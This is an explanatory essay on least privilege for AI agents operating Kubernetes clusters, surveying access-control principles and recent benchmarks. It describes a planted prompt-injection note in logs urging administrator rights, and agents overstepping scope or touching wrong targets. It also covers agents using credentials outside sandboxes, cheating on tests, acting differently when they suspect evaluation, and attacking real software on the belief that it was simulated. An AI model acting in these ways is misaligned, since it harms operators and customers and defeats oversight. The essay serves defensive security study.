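# Least privilege for AI agents that run in production clusters

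## What does least privilege assume, and which assumptions does an AI agent break?

Least privilege limits the harm a program or person can do in a computer system by granting each only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. Administrators have applied this rule for half a century, mostly to software whose behaviour somebody specified in advance. Operations teams are now handing some of the same work to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, picking a tool, running it, reading the result and deciding the next step. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes agents that triage alerts, read logs, apply repairs and write throwaway diagnostic scripts on live clusters, the groups of machines that run a company's services. Capability minimization applies least privilege to everything such an agent can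 use, including its tools, credentials and network access. It restricts what the agent may do in the system without reducing the model's competence.

### Two rules from 1975 and a lost billing file

The standard wording comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which states that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In the first part of the paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they say that the rule primarily limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Their example is the military practice of "need-to-know". Earlier in the paper, they use an airline to show why users should not all have the same authority. A booking clerk can make and cancel reservations for people whose names he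 can supply, but the airline may not want him to print the full list, so a police request for it goes to a manager.

A companion rule, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The checks depend on a foolproof way to identify who sent each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

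A system can check every access, as complete mediation requires, and still allow the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write files there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing data.

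Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority to do something its requester was not entitled to do. The compiler had authority from both the user and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given write. Its code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added the licence. A narrower licence would have protected the billing file but not solved the problem because, as Hardy notes, the statistics file also needed protection from users. Hardy's remedy was the "capability" in an older, technical sense: an unforgeable ticket that both names an object and proves the right to use it.

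### An agent, a cluster and a crashing service

The agent loop starts when a person or an alert supplies a goal. The harness, which is the software around the model, passes the model the goal and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a tool name and arguments. The harness runs that call, or asks a person to approve it first, and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the goal is met. Each result can affect the next choice of tool, and nobody fixes the sequence of calls beforehand. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, so text from one session can affect what the agent does in a later one.

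Kubernetes runs applications across a cluster. People describe the state they want in manifests, files that each declare the desired state of one object, and Kubernetes works to bring it about. The smallest thing Kubernetes runs is a pod, which is one or more containers (packaged programs) that share storage and a network address. People rarely create pods by hand and usually write a Deployment instead, an object that states how many copies of a pod should run and from what template. A controller then repeatedly compares the Deployment with what is actually running and corrects any difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this process to a thermostat.

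Users and built-in controllers make their changes through the API server, which exposes the cluster's programming interface and is therefore the natural place for complete mediation. A program calls the API server under a service account, a non-human identity. Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to that identity, and its grant is the full set of permissions it holds at a given moment. Namespaces divide the cluster into sections. Kubernetes' *Namespaces* explains that an object's name must be unique within its namespace but not across namespaces. Many teams practise GitOps, which means that they keep their manifests in a version-controlled repository and a controller applies whatever they merge. Under the OpenGitOps principles, that controller also keeps comparing the live system with the repository and tries to restore the declared state.

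Now take a cluster with two namespaces, staging (a rehearsal copy) and production (the one customers use). Each holds a Deployment named checkout, which handles payments. A developer tells an agent, "checkout in staging keeps crashing, fix it". The agent works under a service account named ops-agent. The staging manifest looks like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: checkout
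  namespace: staging
spec:
  replicas: 3
  selector:
    matchLabels: {app: checkout}
  template:
    metadata:
      labels: {app: checkout}
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: checkout
        image: registry.example/checkout:4.2
        resources:
          limits: {memory: 256Mi}
```

When the task goes well, the agent lists the pods in staging, sees the status CrashLoopBackOff beside a high restart count, and finds that the machine's kernel keeps killing the container for exceeding its memory limit. It raises the limit to 512Mi. The controller replaces the pods, and the crashes stop. For this task, the agent needs permission to read pods and logs in staging and to change one Deployment there.

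### Four assumptions

It is easy to write that grant down afterwards. The tools that enforce least privilege ask for it beforehand, and they lean on four assumptions about the program they confine:

1. Whoever sets the permissions knows what the program needs before it runs.
2. Code that people can review fixes the program's behaviour.
3. Data that the program reads cannot change its goal.
4. An allowed operation has a predictable effect.

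A phone app's needs can be known in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that an Android app usually serves a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare permissions at installation and a reviewer can examine the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no such declaration, only a request in ordinary language. It needs different permissions to "comment on this issue" than to "summarize it", which the same user may type a minute later.

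In the checkout example, even the full request isn't enough to tell which permissions the repair needs. Someone or something has to read the logs first. If the logs had shown a rejected database password, the repair would have needed access to a Secret, the kind of object that stores credentials. If they had shown a failing machine, it would have needed access to a node object, which doesn't belong to any namespace.

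The permissions an agent needs depend on the plan it chooses as well as the fault it is fixing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) proposes that, among the plans π that reach the goal well enough, the agent should look for one whose required permissions A(π) fit inside the current grant G, or A(π) ⊆ G. In a GitOps cluster, the agent could change the memory limit directly, or it could open a pull request, a proposed edit to the repository that a colleague reviews and merges. The pull request needs no permission to write to the cluster, so a tool that computes the exact minimum for the direct change still grants write access the task doesn't need.

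Starting an agent with few permissions and letting it ask for more makes it harder to determine what the agent can access. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that fixed permissions are fairly easy to design for, but that letting running programs request changes adds much complexity. To find out whether a user named O'Hara can reach a file, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. The same regress applies to ops-agent as soon as it can influence its own permissions.

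Operators tolerate some very powerful programs because they can review the code. The controller behind Deployments creates and removes pods all over the cluster, but its job is narrow and its code is available to read. Podala Narasimha points out that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and whatever text the agent takes in while it works. The same prompt can also produce different outputs from one run to the next. An agent that repaired checkout yesterday by raising a limit may delete the Deployment and recreate it today. Testing gives some idea of how often that happens, but not the assurance of a code review. Christodorescu and colleagues object to using a model as the guard for the same reason. If the model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the other 1%.

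An agent can also follow instructions that someone has planted in the text it reads, which is called prompt injection. Suppose checkout writes each order's delivery note to its log, which the agent reads as part of its job. Anyone who can submit an order to the staging site can write a note that looks like advice from the platform team, saying that this crash goes away once the checkout account has administrator rights. Podala Narasimha lists other places where instructions can be planted, including annotations on cluster objects, incident tickets and the descriptions of third-party tools.

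Forbidding agents from taking any instruction from data would stop much of their useful work, because an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Zhou and Zhang offer a better rule, which is that information may influence a decision without granting authority. For example, a log line can be good evidence that memory ran out, but an agent can't treat it as approval for a new role. This rule is hard to enforce because the enforcing software must track where each piece of text came from and what that source may decide, and the model receives all the text as one stream.

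Predictable effects depend on reviewable code more than they seem to. Permission to change a Deployment covers raising its memory limit and also setting its replicas to zero, which takes the service down. RBAC rules do not check the contents of the change. This hardly matters for a conventional program, because its code only ever sends one kind of change. But ops-agent could send any change the permission allows. If its grant spans both namespaces, a call with the wrong namespace changes the production checkout, and the API server will authorize it. An action like that, on the wrong object or with wider effect than the task called for, is an overstep, and it can happen without an attacker.

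Repetition can also turn a harmless operation into a harmful one. If the team manages staging through GitOps and the agent patches the live Deployment directly, the GitOps controller will reset the memory limit to 256Mi. The crash returns, the agent patches again, and each round restarts the pods. A check that evaluates each request separately would allow every one.

### Administrators and hijacked programs

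Many of these problems predate agents. An on-call engineer with the same ticket does not know in advance what access she will need, nobody has reviewed her next command, and she can type it into the wrong window. Organisations have mostly accepted these risks, giving administrators broad standing permissions (ones that stay in force between tasks) and relying on training, judgement and accountability. The agent differs most in how it treats text. Phishing works on people, but an engineer who finds an instruction in a delivery note will normally recognise that it is out of place, which agents do not do reliably.

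Ordinary programs have long been hijacked too, and sandboxes and narrow permissions exist partly for that reason. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) trace many software vulnerabilities to computers that keep code and data in the same memory, and injection attacks on websites to a similar mix-up. But taking over an ordinary program usually requires a defect, which a patch can remove, whereas an agent is meant to adjust its course to what it reads, so text can redirect it even when it has no defect.

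Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that the nearest precedent is software that loads new code while running, as a browser does with every page. Browsers made this tolerable because they generally know which address a script came from and confine the script accordingly. Agents don't have either advantage yet, because the origin of an instruction is hard to establish once it is in the context, and the model separates trusted from untrusted text probabilistically at best.

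AI agents are new mainly because they combine, in one program, an administrator's ability to improvise, a machine's credentials, and behavior that text can redirect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same view and states that none of the underlying principles is new. It also describes a split between roles that older access control could often ignore. In the checkout case, the developer makes the request, the model chooses the action, the harness holds the credential and the API server carries out the action. The API server identifies the caller only as ops-agent. If ops-agent has rights in production and the developer has none, the agent can use its rights to do something the developer isn't allowed to do, as Hardy's compiler did when a user gave it a file name. With an agent, the text that directs the action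 can come from a log line as easily as from the user.

How much of least privilege survives depends partly on where one puts the limit. Zhang and colleagues hold that the 1975 principles remain the right guide, though they concede that static, hand-written policies quickly become inadequate when plans keep changing. Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defences built on the model itself may be impossible. Podala Narasimha would design every control as if an attacker already controlled the agent, and proposes a set of measurements but reports no measured attack rates. These positions are more compatible than they seem. If ops-agent has no permissions in production, and no other credential or route that leads there, then no output of the model can change the production checkout, whatever was in the log. This limit holds even if the agent is unpredictable, but predictability is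 needed to work out a tight grant in advance and to assume that whatever happens inside the grant is acceptable.

Existing cluster tools rely on those two things to very different degrees, so each tool needs its own assessment. Some may work for agents unchanged, some may need additions, and some may not work for agents at all.

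## How often do agents overstep while using permissions they validly hold?

In controlled experiments, agents overstepped often. When researchers gave agents vague instructions for simulated operations work, the agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, depending on the agent and model. When researchers planted malicious instructions in the material agents read, most of the attacks succeeded. The agents rarely had to defeat an access control, because their existing tools and credentials were enough. The rates depend heavily on each test's design, and the newest models increasingly behave as though they might be in a test.

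### Vague instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that measures what agents do with honest but incomplete requests. It has 69 task families from DevOps, the combined work of developing and running software. Several resemble the checkout repair, such as deleting a crash-looping pod, restarting a Deployment or rolling back a staging release. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a published vulnerability or the known behaviour of a tool.

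For every family they wrote one fully explicit instruction, then produced 31 variants by swapping phrases along three axes:

- **Clarity of intent**, with four levels. The clearest states the action in full. The others strip out context and add hints of a production setting.
- **Certainty of target**, with four levels. The most certain gives an object's full, unique name. The least certain uses a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
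- **Blast radius**, with two levels. The operation either touches something contained, or something shared where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family and 2,208 prompts in all. In the checkout case, "raise the memory limit on the Deployment checkout in the namespace staging" would be at the certain end of the target axis, and "fix the one that keeps dying" would be near the uncertain end. The environment, the tools and the correct action stayed the same across all 32 wordings, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording.

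Each run took place in an isolated container, and no person approved the agent's commands. A program then checked the command logs and the state of the environment before and after the run against a handwritten list of what the agent should change and what it had to leave alone. It recorded whether the agent performed the intended action (I), touched a wrong target (W) or exceeded the necessary scope (O). A safe success is I ∧ ¬W ∧ ¬O, and an overstep is W ∨ O. An agent that repairs the right Deployment but also restarts a neighbouring one has overstepped, even though it finished the job.

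Ji and colleagues tested five pairs of harness and model. Among runs in which the agent acted at all, between 55.8% and 67.8% overstepped. The paper's abstract gives the same range for "runs" without saying that it excludes those in which the agent did not act. The exclusion makes a large difference because most of the pairs acted in only about half of their runs.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success, all runs | Overstep, all runs | Overstep, acted runs |
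|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

The choice of denominator even changes which agent looks worst. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in the largest share of all runs because it nearly always did something, but once it acted it was no more likely to overstep than the others. For a team deciding whether to leave an agent unattended, the all-run rate is the relevant one. The acted-run rate is better for judging how far to trust a change the agent has just made. (The paper also has a column for runs with no recorded action, but it can't be right as printed. Added to safe successes and oversteps, it comes to between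 115% and 121%, though the definitions make the three exclusive.)

The target axis had by far the strongest effect. With a uniquely named target, 67.9% of acted runs were safe successes. With the vaguest wording, 8.6% were. The share of acted runs that touched a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Agents did become slightly more reluctant, acting in 59.5% of runs at the vague end against 70.9% at the certain end, but this was nowhere near enough to compensate. Multiplying the action rate by the acted-run overstep rate gives oversteps in roughly 23% of all runs with a named target and 54% with the vaguest one. So naming the target helps enormously and still leaves a lot of oversteps. (These pooled figures lean towards DeepSeek-v4, which supplied more of the scored runs.)

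Vague intent reduced safe success less than an unclear object did. Among runs in which the agent acted, the safe success rate fell from 50.9% with the clearest statements of what the user wanted to 29.4% with the vaguest. Ji and colleagues think that an agent can often work out the intended action if it knows the object, but that without the object it has to pick a plausible candidate from whatever is nearby.

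Agents' behavior barely changed when the instruction suggested greater potential damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording described a contained operation and 64.0% when it described a shared or irreversible one. When they acted, they succeeded safely 42.4% of the time in the first case and 43.0% in the second. This is worrying for anyone relying on an agent's own caution, since an on-call engineer would normally slow down at the word "production". However, the experiment changed only the instruction, so it measured how agents respond to a description of danger. An agent that inspected its surroundings would have found the same environment both times.

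The rate of overstepping also varied with the kind of surface the task touched. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 59.8% of scored runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and observability, counting runs where the agent did nothing. The rate was never above 38% on the other seven kinds of surface. Another 12.6% of infrastructure runs were safe successes, which by definition stay in scope, so agents acted in at least 89.8% of runs there, a higher share than overall.

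Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call shared control planes. Routing rules, quotas and alert settings apply to many things at once, so a loosely written rule to silence one alert can silence others too, whereas deleting a stale branch affects only that branch. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about wording. The researchers could reword a task without changing the task itself, but they couldn't move the same task from a Git repository to a load balancer. Only 15 of the 69 task families are on the two high-risk surfaces. The paper is also inconsistent about the infrastructure surface, listing seven task families in one place and mentioning three in another.

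How often agents asked the user instead of guessing varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Outright refusal never exceeded 2.5%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under Codex but only 10.5% under OpenCode, so Ji and colleagues recommend a harness that gives the model an explicit way to ask. However, the model's overstep rate across all runs was almost the same under both harnesses, and its rate of safe successes was ten percentage points lower under Codex, which suggests that the extra questions mostly replaced outcomes other than oversteps.

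These percentages are not forecasts for a live cluster. The researchers chose how many vague prompts to include. Three quarters of the 2,208 prompts leave the target less than certain, and a different mix of tickets would give a different average. Two of the three models were small. A mock interface copied the commands and output of heavy tools, including the Kubernetes command-line tool kubectl, so no real API server handled the Kubernetes tasks. The scoring also counted only one action per task as safe and may have penalized some defensible alternatives.

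Confirmation was off throughout. Turning it on would presumably catch some oversteps, but it is unclear how many, since Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of its Claude Code tool approve 93% of permission prompts. Ji and colleagues describe their overstep rates as a lower bound, but this is hard to reconcile with their observation that production adds human approval and context for identifying the target, both of which should lower the rate.

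### Planted instructions

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents resist prompt injection. Their test environment, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real tool servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to models. The servers provide 122 tools for jobs such as managing cloud machines and databases, sending email and changing files.

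A language model wrote 100 legitimate requests and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason attached to the malicious request. The legitimate requests needed 5.67 tools on average. The researchers planted the malicious requests in outside content that agents received while working on the legitimate ones. They paired each legitimate request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, giving 500 attacks per model in each of two modes. In the first mode, the agent chose each tool after seeing the last result, as ops-agent does. In the second, it wrote a full plan before starting.

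The attacks succeeded in 84.8% of cases on average across GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3. The average was 90.55% for agents that chose their actions one step at a time and 79.05% for agents that planned first. Planning helped Gemini 3 Flash most, cutting the rate from 94.6% to 74.6%, but the rate for DeepSeek-v3 went up slightly. Planning first would also be hard to use for the checkout repair, because the agent can't make a useful plan until it has read the logs, including the planted text.

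Unlike UnderSpecBench, GrantBox found that agents were somewhat more cautious when an attack could do more damage. Attacks that tampered with a workspace, such as by mislabelling tasks, were usually the most successful. The model sometimes asked for confirmation before destroying data or disrupting infrastructure, especially when it had planned first. But even with a plan, GPT-5 carried out 68.2% of the attacks on infrastructure.

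GrantBox's 84.8% figure is for models with tools but no defences. A deployed agent might have text filters, checks on its plan or tighter permissions. The paper gives no rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded, which makes the figure difficult to compare with others. A single generator also produced all the attacks, and someone who had studied a particular agent might do better or worse.

The problem persists in newer models. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) ran 328 cases on every combination of four harnesses and five models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each case adds one piece of hostile content to an ordinary office or coding task, for example in a file, a web page, a tool or the agent's stored memory. Of the 6,560 runs, 68.0% were unsafe. In 97% of those, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result would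 have noticed nothing.

The drop from GrantBox's 84.8% to AgentS4D's 68.0% isn't evidence of progress between generations of models, because AgentS4D uses different tasks, counts a prohibited attempt as unsafe even if it fails, and includes some hostile additions to the user's own message. Its harnesses kept their native permission behaviour, but software answered the permission prompts. In both experiments, the user's task was legitimate and outside text redirected the agent.

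### Weakened sandboxes and suspected tests

Both benchmarks predate the models released in autumn 2026. For those models, some of the most relevant figures come from Anthropic's tests in deliberately weakened sandboxes. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files, credentials and networks a program can reach. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

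Credentials that nobody meant to give an agent still work like any other permission. If someone leaves a production token in a directory that ops-agent can read, the API server will accept the token from ops-agent just as it would from the token's owner. The agent can then do whatever the token allows, and the list of permissions attached to its service account won't show that access.

The description of the test matches Siren, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani presented two weeks later in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026). Siren gives a model a routine task and puts something outside the sandbox that would help finish it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani distinguish reaching outside the sandbox from what the model then does there. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. If the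 3.1% does come from Siren, it probably measures only misbehavior after the model reaches outside, and the model probably reaches outside far more often.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that some simple changes at deployment cut how often agents reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. The measures they tried include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses. The rate therefore depends partly on the prompt, so a team that writes a different prompt can't assume it will get the same rate.

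The fall from 39% to 3.1% is weaker evidence of better behaviour if the models suspected they were being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in the institute's testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. A model that suspects this may behave better than it would in real use, so 3.1% may be too low an estimate for a production cluster.

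A model may suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In Anthropic's own audits, investigators looked for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. They found strong signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of which way the choices moved, or how far. The criticism seems fair. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox test with a lower awareness score. This is slight evidence that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the two awareness scores are too close to settle the question.

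The most direct evidence is a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) took a test environment with a tempting shortcut and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Taking a shortcut in a benchmark also differs from using somebody else's credential, so the ratio can't be used to correct the 3.1%. The experiment does show that this model's belief that it is being tested can change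 a measured rate by a factor of about five.

Believing it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security evaluation. In the recreations, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

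The 39% sandbox figure for Mythos 5 remains concerning even if the model thought nothing in the sandbox was real, because a model can make the same mistake about a production system. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is encouraging, but it is weak grounds for giving an agent more access, since the model may have suspected a test and behaved better than it otherwise would.

### Right verb, wrong object

Suppose the team gives ops-agent a sensible grant for the checkout repair, which lets it read pods and logs and patch Deployments, but only in staging. Staging might hold forty Deployments, and the grant covers all of them. If two are named checkout and checkout-legacy and the developer writes "fix the old checkout", the agent has to decide which one she means. A patch to either uses the same verb on the same type of object in the same namespace, so a check on those three things will allow both.

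The namespace limit is still worth having because it blocks mistaken changes to other namespaces and returns an error. UnderSpecBench's results don't show how common these mistakes are. Its measure of excess scope combines them with overly broad commands on the correct object, which the limit would not block. Its wrong-target rate, between 13.1% and 31.8% of all runs, includes wrong objects both inside and outside the right namespace.

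A tighter grant could name the one Deployment that the agent may change. That would address the checkout-legacy case if whoever writes the grant knows the right name before the agent starts. But agents overstepped most on the vaguest requests, where the user has left out the name. If the agent guesses the name and the system issues a matching grant, the grant will allow changes to that Deployment even if the guess is wrong.

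## Can the smallest sufficient set of permissions be worked out before a task begins?

Software can work out the smallest sufficient set of permissions if someone has already listed the operations the task needs, although there may be several minimal sets and no agreed way to rank them. Repairs on a cluster rarely come with such a list. An administrator, a log-mining tool or a language model can propose permissions in advance, but each has trouble with some of the cases that matter most, such as new faults, rare emergencies and vague requests. Granting read access first, and deciding which changes to allow once the agent has a diagnosis, removes much of the guesswork.

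### Minimal does not mean smallest

A grant is sufficient for a task if it allows every operation the task needs, and minimal if no other sufficient grant allows strictly less. Xu (2026) formalizes these definitions in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. Let T be the set of operations the task needs and M(G) the set that grant G allows. Then G is sufficient if T ⊆ M(G), and minimal if no sufficient grant G′ has M(G′) ⊊ M(G).

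Suppose a task only has to read logs, and the service offers two permissions that allow this. One also allows deleting pods, and the other also allows reading passwords. Both are minimal, because the service offers nothing narrower that works. Neither contains the other, so neither is smaller. Xu calls such grants incomparable.

To find out how often this happens, Xu used the tables in which Microsoft and Google publish which permissions authorize which operations. The Microsoft tables cover Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 mail, files and user directories. Xu built tasks by grouping related operations, such as all the methods for one kind of Google resource, and listed every minimal grant for each task. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Graph tasks had no unique minimum, depending on how the program signs in (the 33.3% figure is based on only 24 tasks). The share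 was 3.2% for Google resource tasks, which fits with Google's finer-grained permissions. Nobody knows how often real agents meet tasks with no unique minimum, since Xu generated the tasks from the tables and not from agents' work.

One of the Google cases is reading project metadata in BigQuery, a data warehouse. A program can do this with the permission `bigquery`, which allows 286 methods across 10 services, or with `cloud-platform.read-only`, which allows 565 methods across 27. But 144 of the `bigquery` methods change something, compared with 61 of the `cloud-platform.read-only` methods. (Xu infers changes mainly from the type of web request, which probably explains why the read-only count is above zero.) A team would prefer `bigquery` if it was worried about leaks and `cloud-platform.read-only` if it was worried about damage.

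A single privilege score usually doesn't settle the choice between two incomparable permissions. Microsoft rates nearly every Graph permission from 1 to 4, but in the two main sign-in modes it gave 67.4% and 74.4% of incomparable pairs the same rating. In one such pair, both permissions are rated 4, but one reaches 355 endpoints and the other reaches 11.

Xu also had six frontier models choose among grants. When every option was minimal and the models were given only the permission names, they picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. Adding the number of operations each grant allowed raised the first figure to 79.9%. In a second test, Xu included larger grants and told the models to choose the grant that gave the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another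 option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures (operations, changes, services reached and administrative access) and better on at least one.

The models were very good at avoiding plainly excessive grants but much worse at choosing among the rest. The test was also easier than a deployed agent's job, because every option on the list was sufficient and the models never had to work out what the task needed.

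### A different plan needs different permissions

The operations in Xu's tasks are fixed in advance. When that is so, the smallest sufficient set of permissions is usually easier to work out in Kubernetes than in Graph, because a team writes its own roles and can list only the API calls a task makes. But an agent chooses which calls to make, so the team can't simply list them beforehand.

One plan may need a permission that another plan for the same task does not, as with the direct patch and the pull request. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent preparing a report can process approved records locally or send a larger dataset to a hosted analysis service. The research system MiniScope selects permissions for a plan the agent has already proposed, so if the agent proposed using the hosted service, MiniScope would grant whatever that plan needs.

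The agent looks for a plan whose permissions fit inside the current grant, A(π) ⊆ G. It searches only Π_q(g), the set of plans that reach goal g with at least quality q, because without that threshold a plan that hardly attempts the job would qualify. If no adequate plan fits, the agent can ask for a specific extension of the grant, offer a reduced result or ask the user what they meant.

This condition finds plans that fit a grant somebody has already issued. It doesn't determine what that grant should be, and here incomparable choices come back. None of these papers works through a Kubernetes case, but it is easy to construct one. Suppose checkout in staging has hung and only needs a restart. The agent could do this in two ways:

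- **Delete its pods.** The Deployment's controller will create replacements. This needs the delete verb on pods in staging. Kubernetes gives replacement pods new names, so a lasting rule can't practically list only checkout's pods, and the permission reaches every pod in the namespace.
- **Patch its Deployment.** A small change to the pod template, such as a new timestamp in an annotation, makes the controller replace the pods. This needs the patch verb on one named Deployment, but the same permission lets the agent change the container image.

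Neither permission is a subset of the other. The patch permission is better if the team mostly fears that the agent will pick the wrong object, as agents often did in UnderSpecBench, because it covers only checkout. If planted instructions are the main worry, the delete permission is arguably better, because deleting pods in staging causes an interruption that controllers mostly repair, whereas a changed image can run an attacker's code with whatever credentials checkout holds. In production, where customers would notice the interruption, the patch permission might be better even against planted instructions.

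The team could avoid the choice by writing a small service that only restarts checkout, and letting the agent call nothing else. Similarly, Xu points out that vendors could always add a narrower permission covering what two incomparable ones share. Both approaches require someone to anticipate the task.

### Administrators and logs

An administrator who writes the role by hand can use knowledge that isn't in any log or prompt, such as which namespace customers depend on. She can also prepare for an emergency that hasn't happened yet. But she has to write one role for many future tasks. The agent can't repair a failing machine without access to node objects, but if she includes that access, the agent also holds it during the months when no machine fails. Surapani and colleagues note that developers are tempted to give agents broad tools and credentials at the start because agents are useful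 when they can improvise.

A handwritten role has the advantage that a vague request can't widen it. The agent gets the same permissions for "Fix the old one" as for a precise instruction. Those permissions may still cover forty Deployments, so the role limits what a wrong guess can affect but doesn't prevent one.

Log mining derives permissions from a record of what a program has done, so the administrator doesn't have to predict them. The Kubernetes API server can log each request with the caller, the verb and the object. The tool audit2rbac turns one user's logged requests into roles that would allow those requests. *KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that condenses the logs for each service and then passes them through a series of language-model prompts. It produces role manifests with reasons attached, and operators decide whether to apply them. It can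 also trim existing roles.

The researchers tested both tools on demonstration shopping applications with simulated customers. They measured precision, the share of a generated role's permissions that the logs supported, and recall, the share of log-supported permissions that the role included. KubeGuard with GPT-4o scored 1.00 on both. audit2rbac also had perfect recall, but its precision was 0.208, meaning the logs did not support about four in five of the permissions it granted. Sgan Cohen and colleagues note that audit2rbac groups requests by user, while KubeGuard groups them by pod. If this difference explains the gap in precision, the gap should shrink for an agent like ops-agent, provided nothing else uses its service account.

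KubeGuard's perfect score depends on the model and the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that a company can run itself, precision fell to 0.616 and recall to 0.689. Even with GPT-4o, adding explanations of the log data to the prompts cut F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 1.00 to 0.735.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers took the correct answers from the logs, so a score of 1.00 means that the role matches what the application did while they were recording it. This may be nearly enough for a conventional service. Sgan Cohen and colleagues ran the applications for a week and found that the condensed audit logs had almost stopped changing after about 1.75 days. But load generators produced that traffic, and the researchers stress that operators need representative activity.

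Two days of logs, or even two months, are unlikely to represent all the work of an agent that repairs faults. If every checkout crash so far came from a memory limit, the logs show the agent patching Deployments but never reading Secrets. A role mined from them will block the agent the first time it needs to read a Secret to fix a wrong database password. Rare emergencies are even harder to capture, because nobody wants to cause one just to record it. An agent may also choose a new plan for an old fault and be blocked because the role only allows the old plan.

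Another problem with mining an agent's logs is that they include its mistakes. If ops-agent once restarted checkout-legacy by accident, the log contains a successful request that looks like a legitimate one, and the mined role will allow it again. The team could discard permissions that the agent used only once or twice, which would remove some mistaken permissions but also the one it needed for last year's emergency. Frequency alone can't separate the two, so someone has to review the history before the role is mined.

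### Asking a model to predict the grant

A model can at least take the specific task into account. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes that submitting a task should authorize only the operations the task implies. A request to send Bob $100 would permit that transfer and no other. This works best when the request names everything that matters. "Fix checkout" does not, because somebody has to read the logs before the necessary API calls are known. Surapani and colleagues point out that it can be unclear how to divide a task into operations, and that a manipulated prompt can include more than the user intended.

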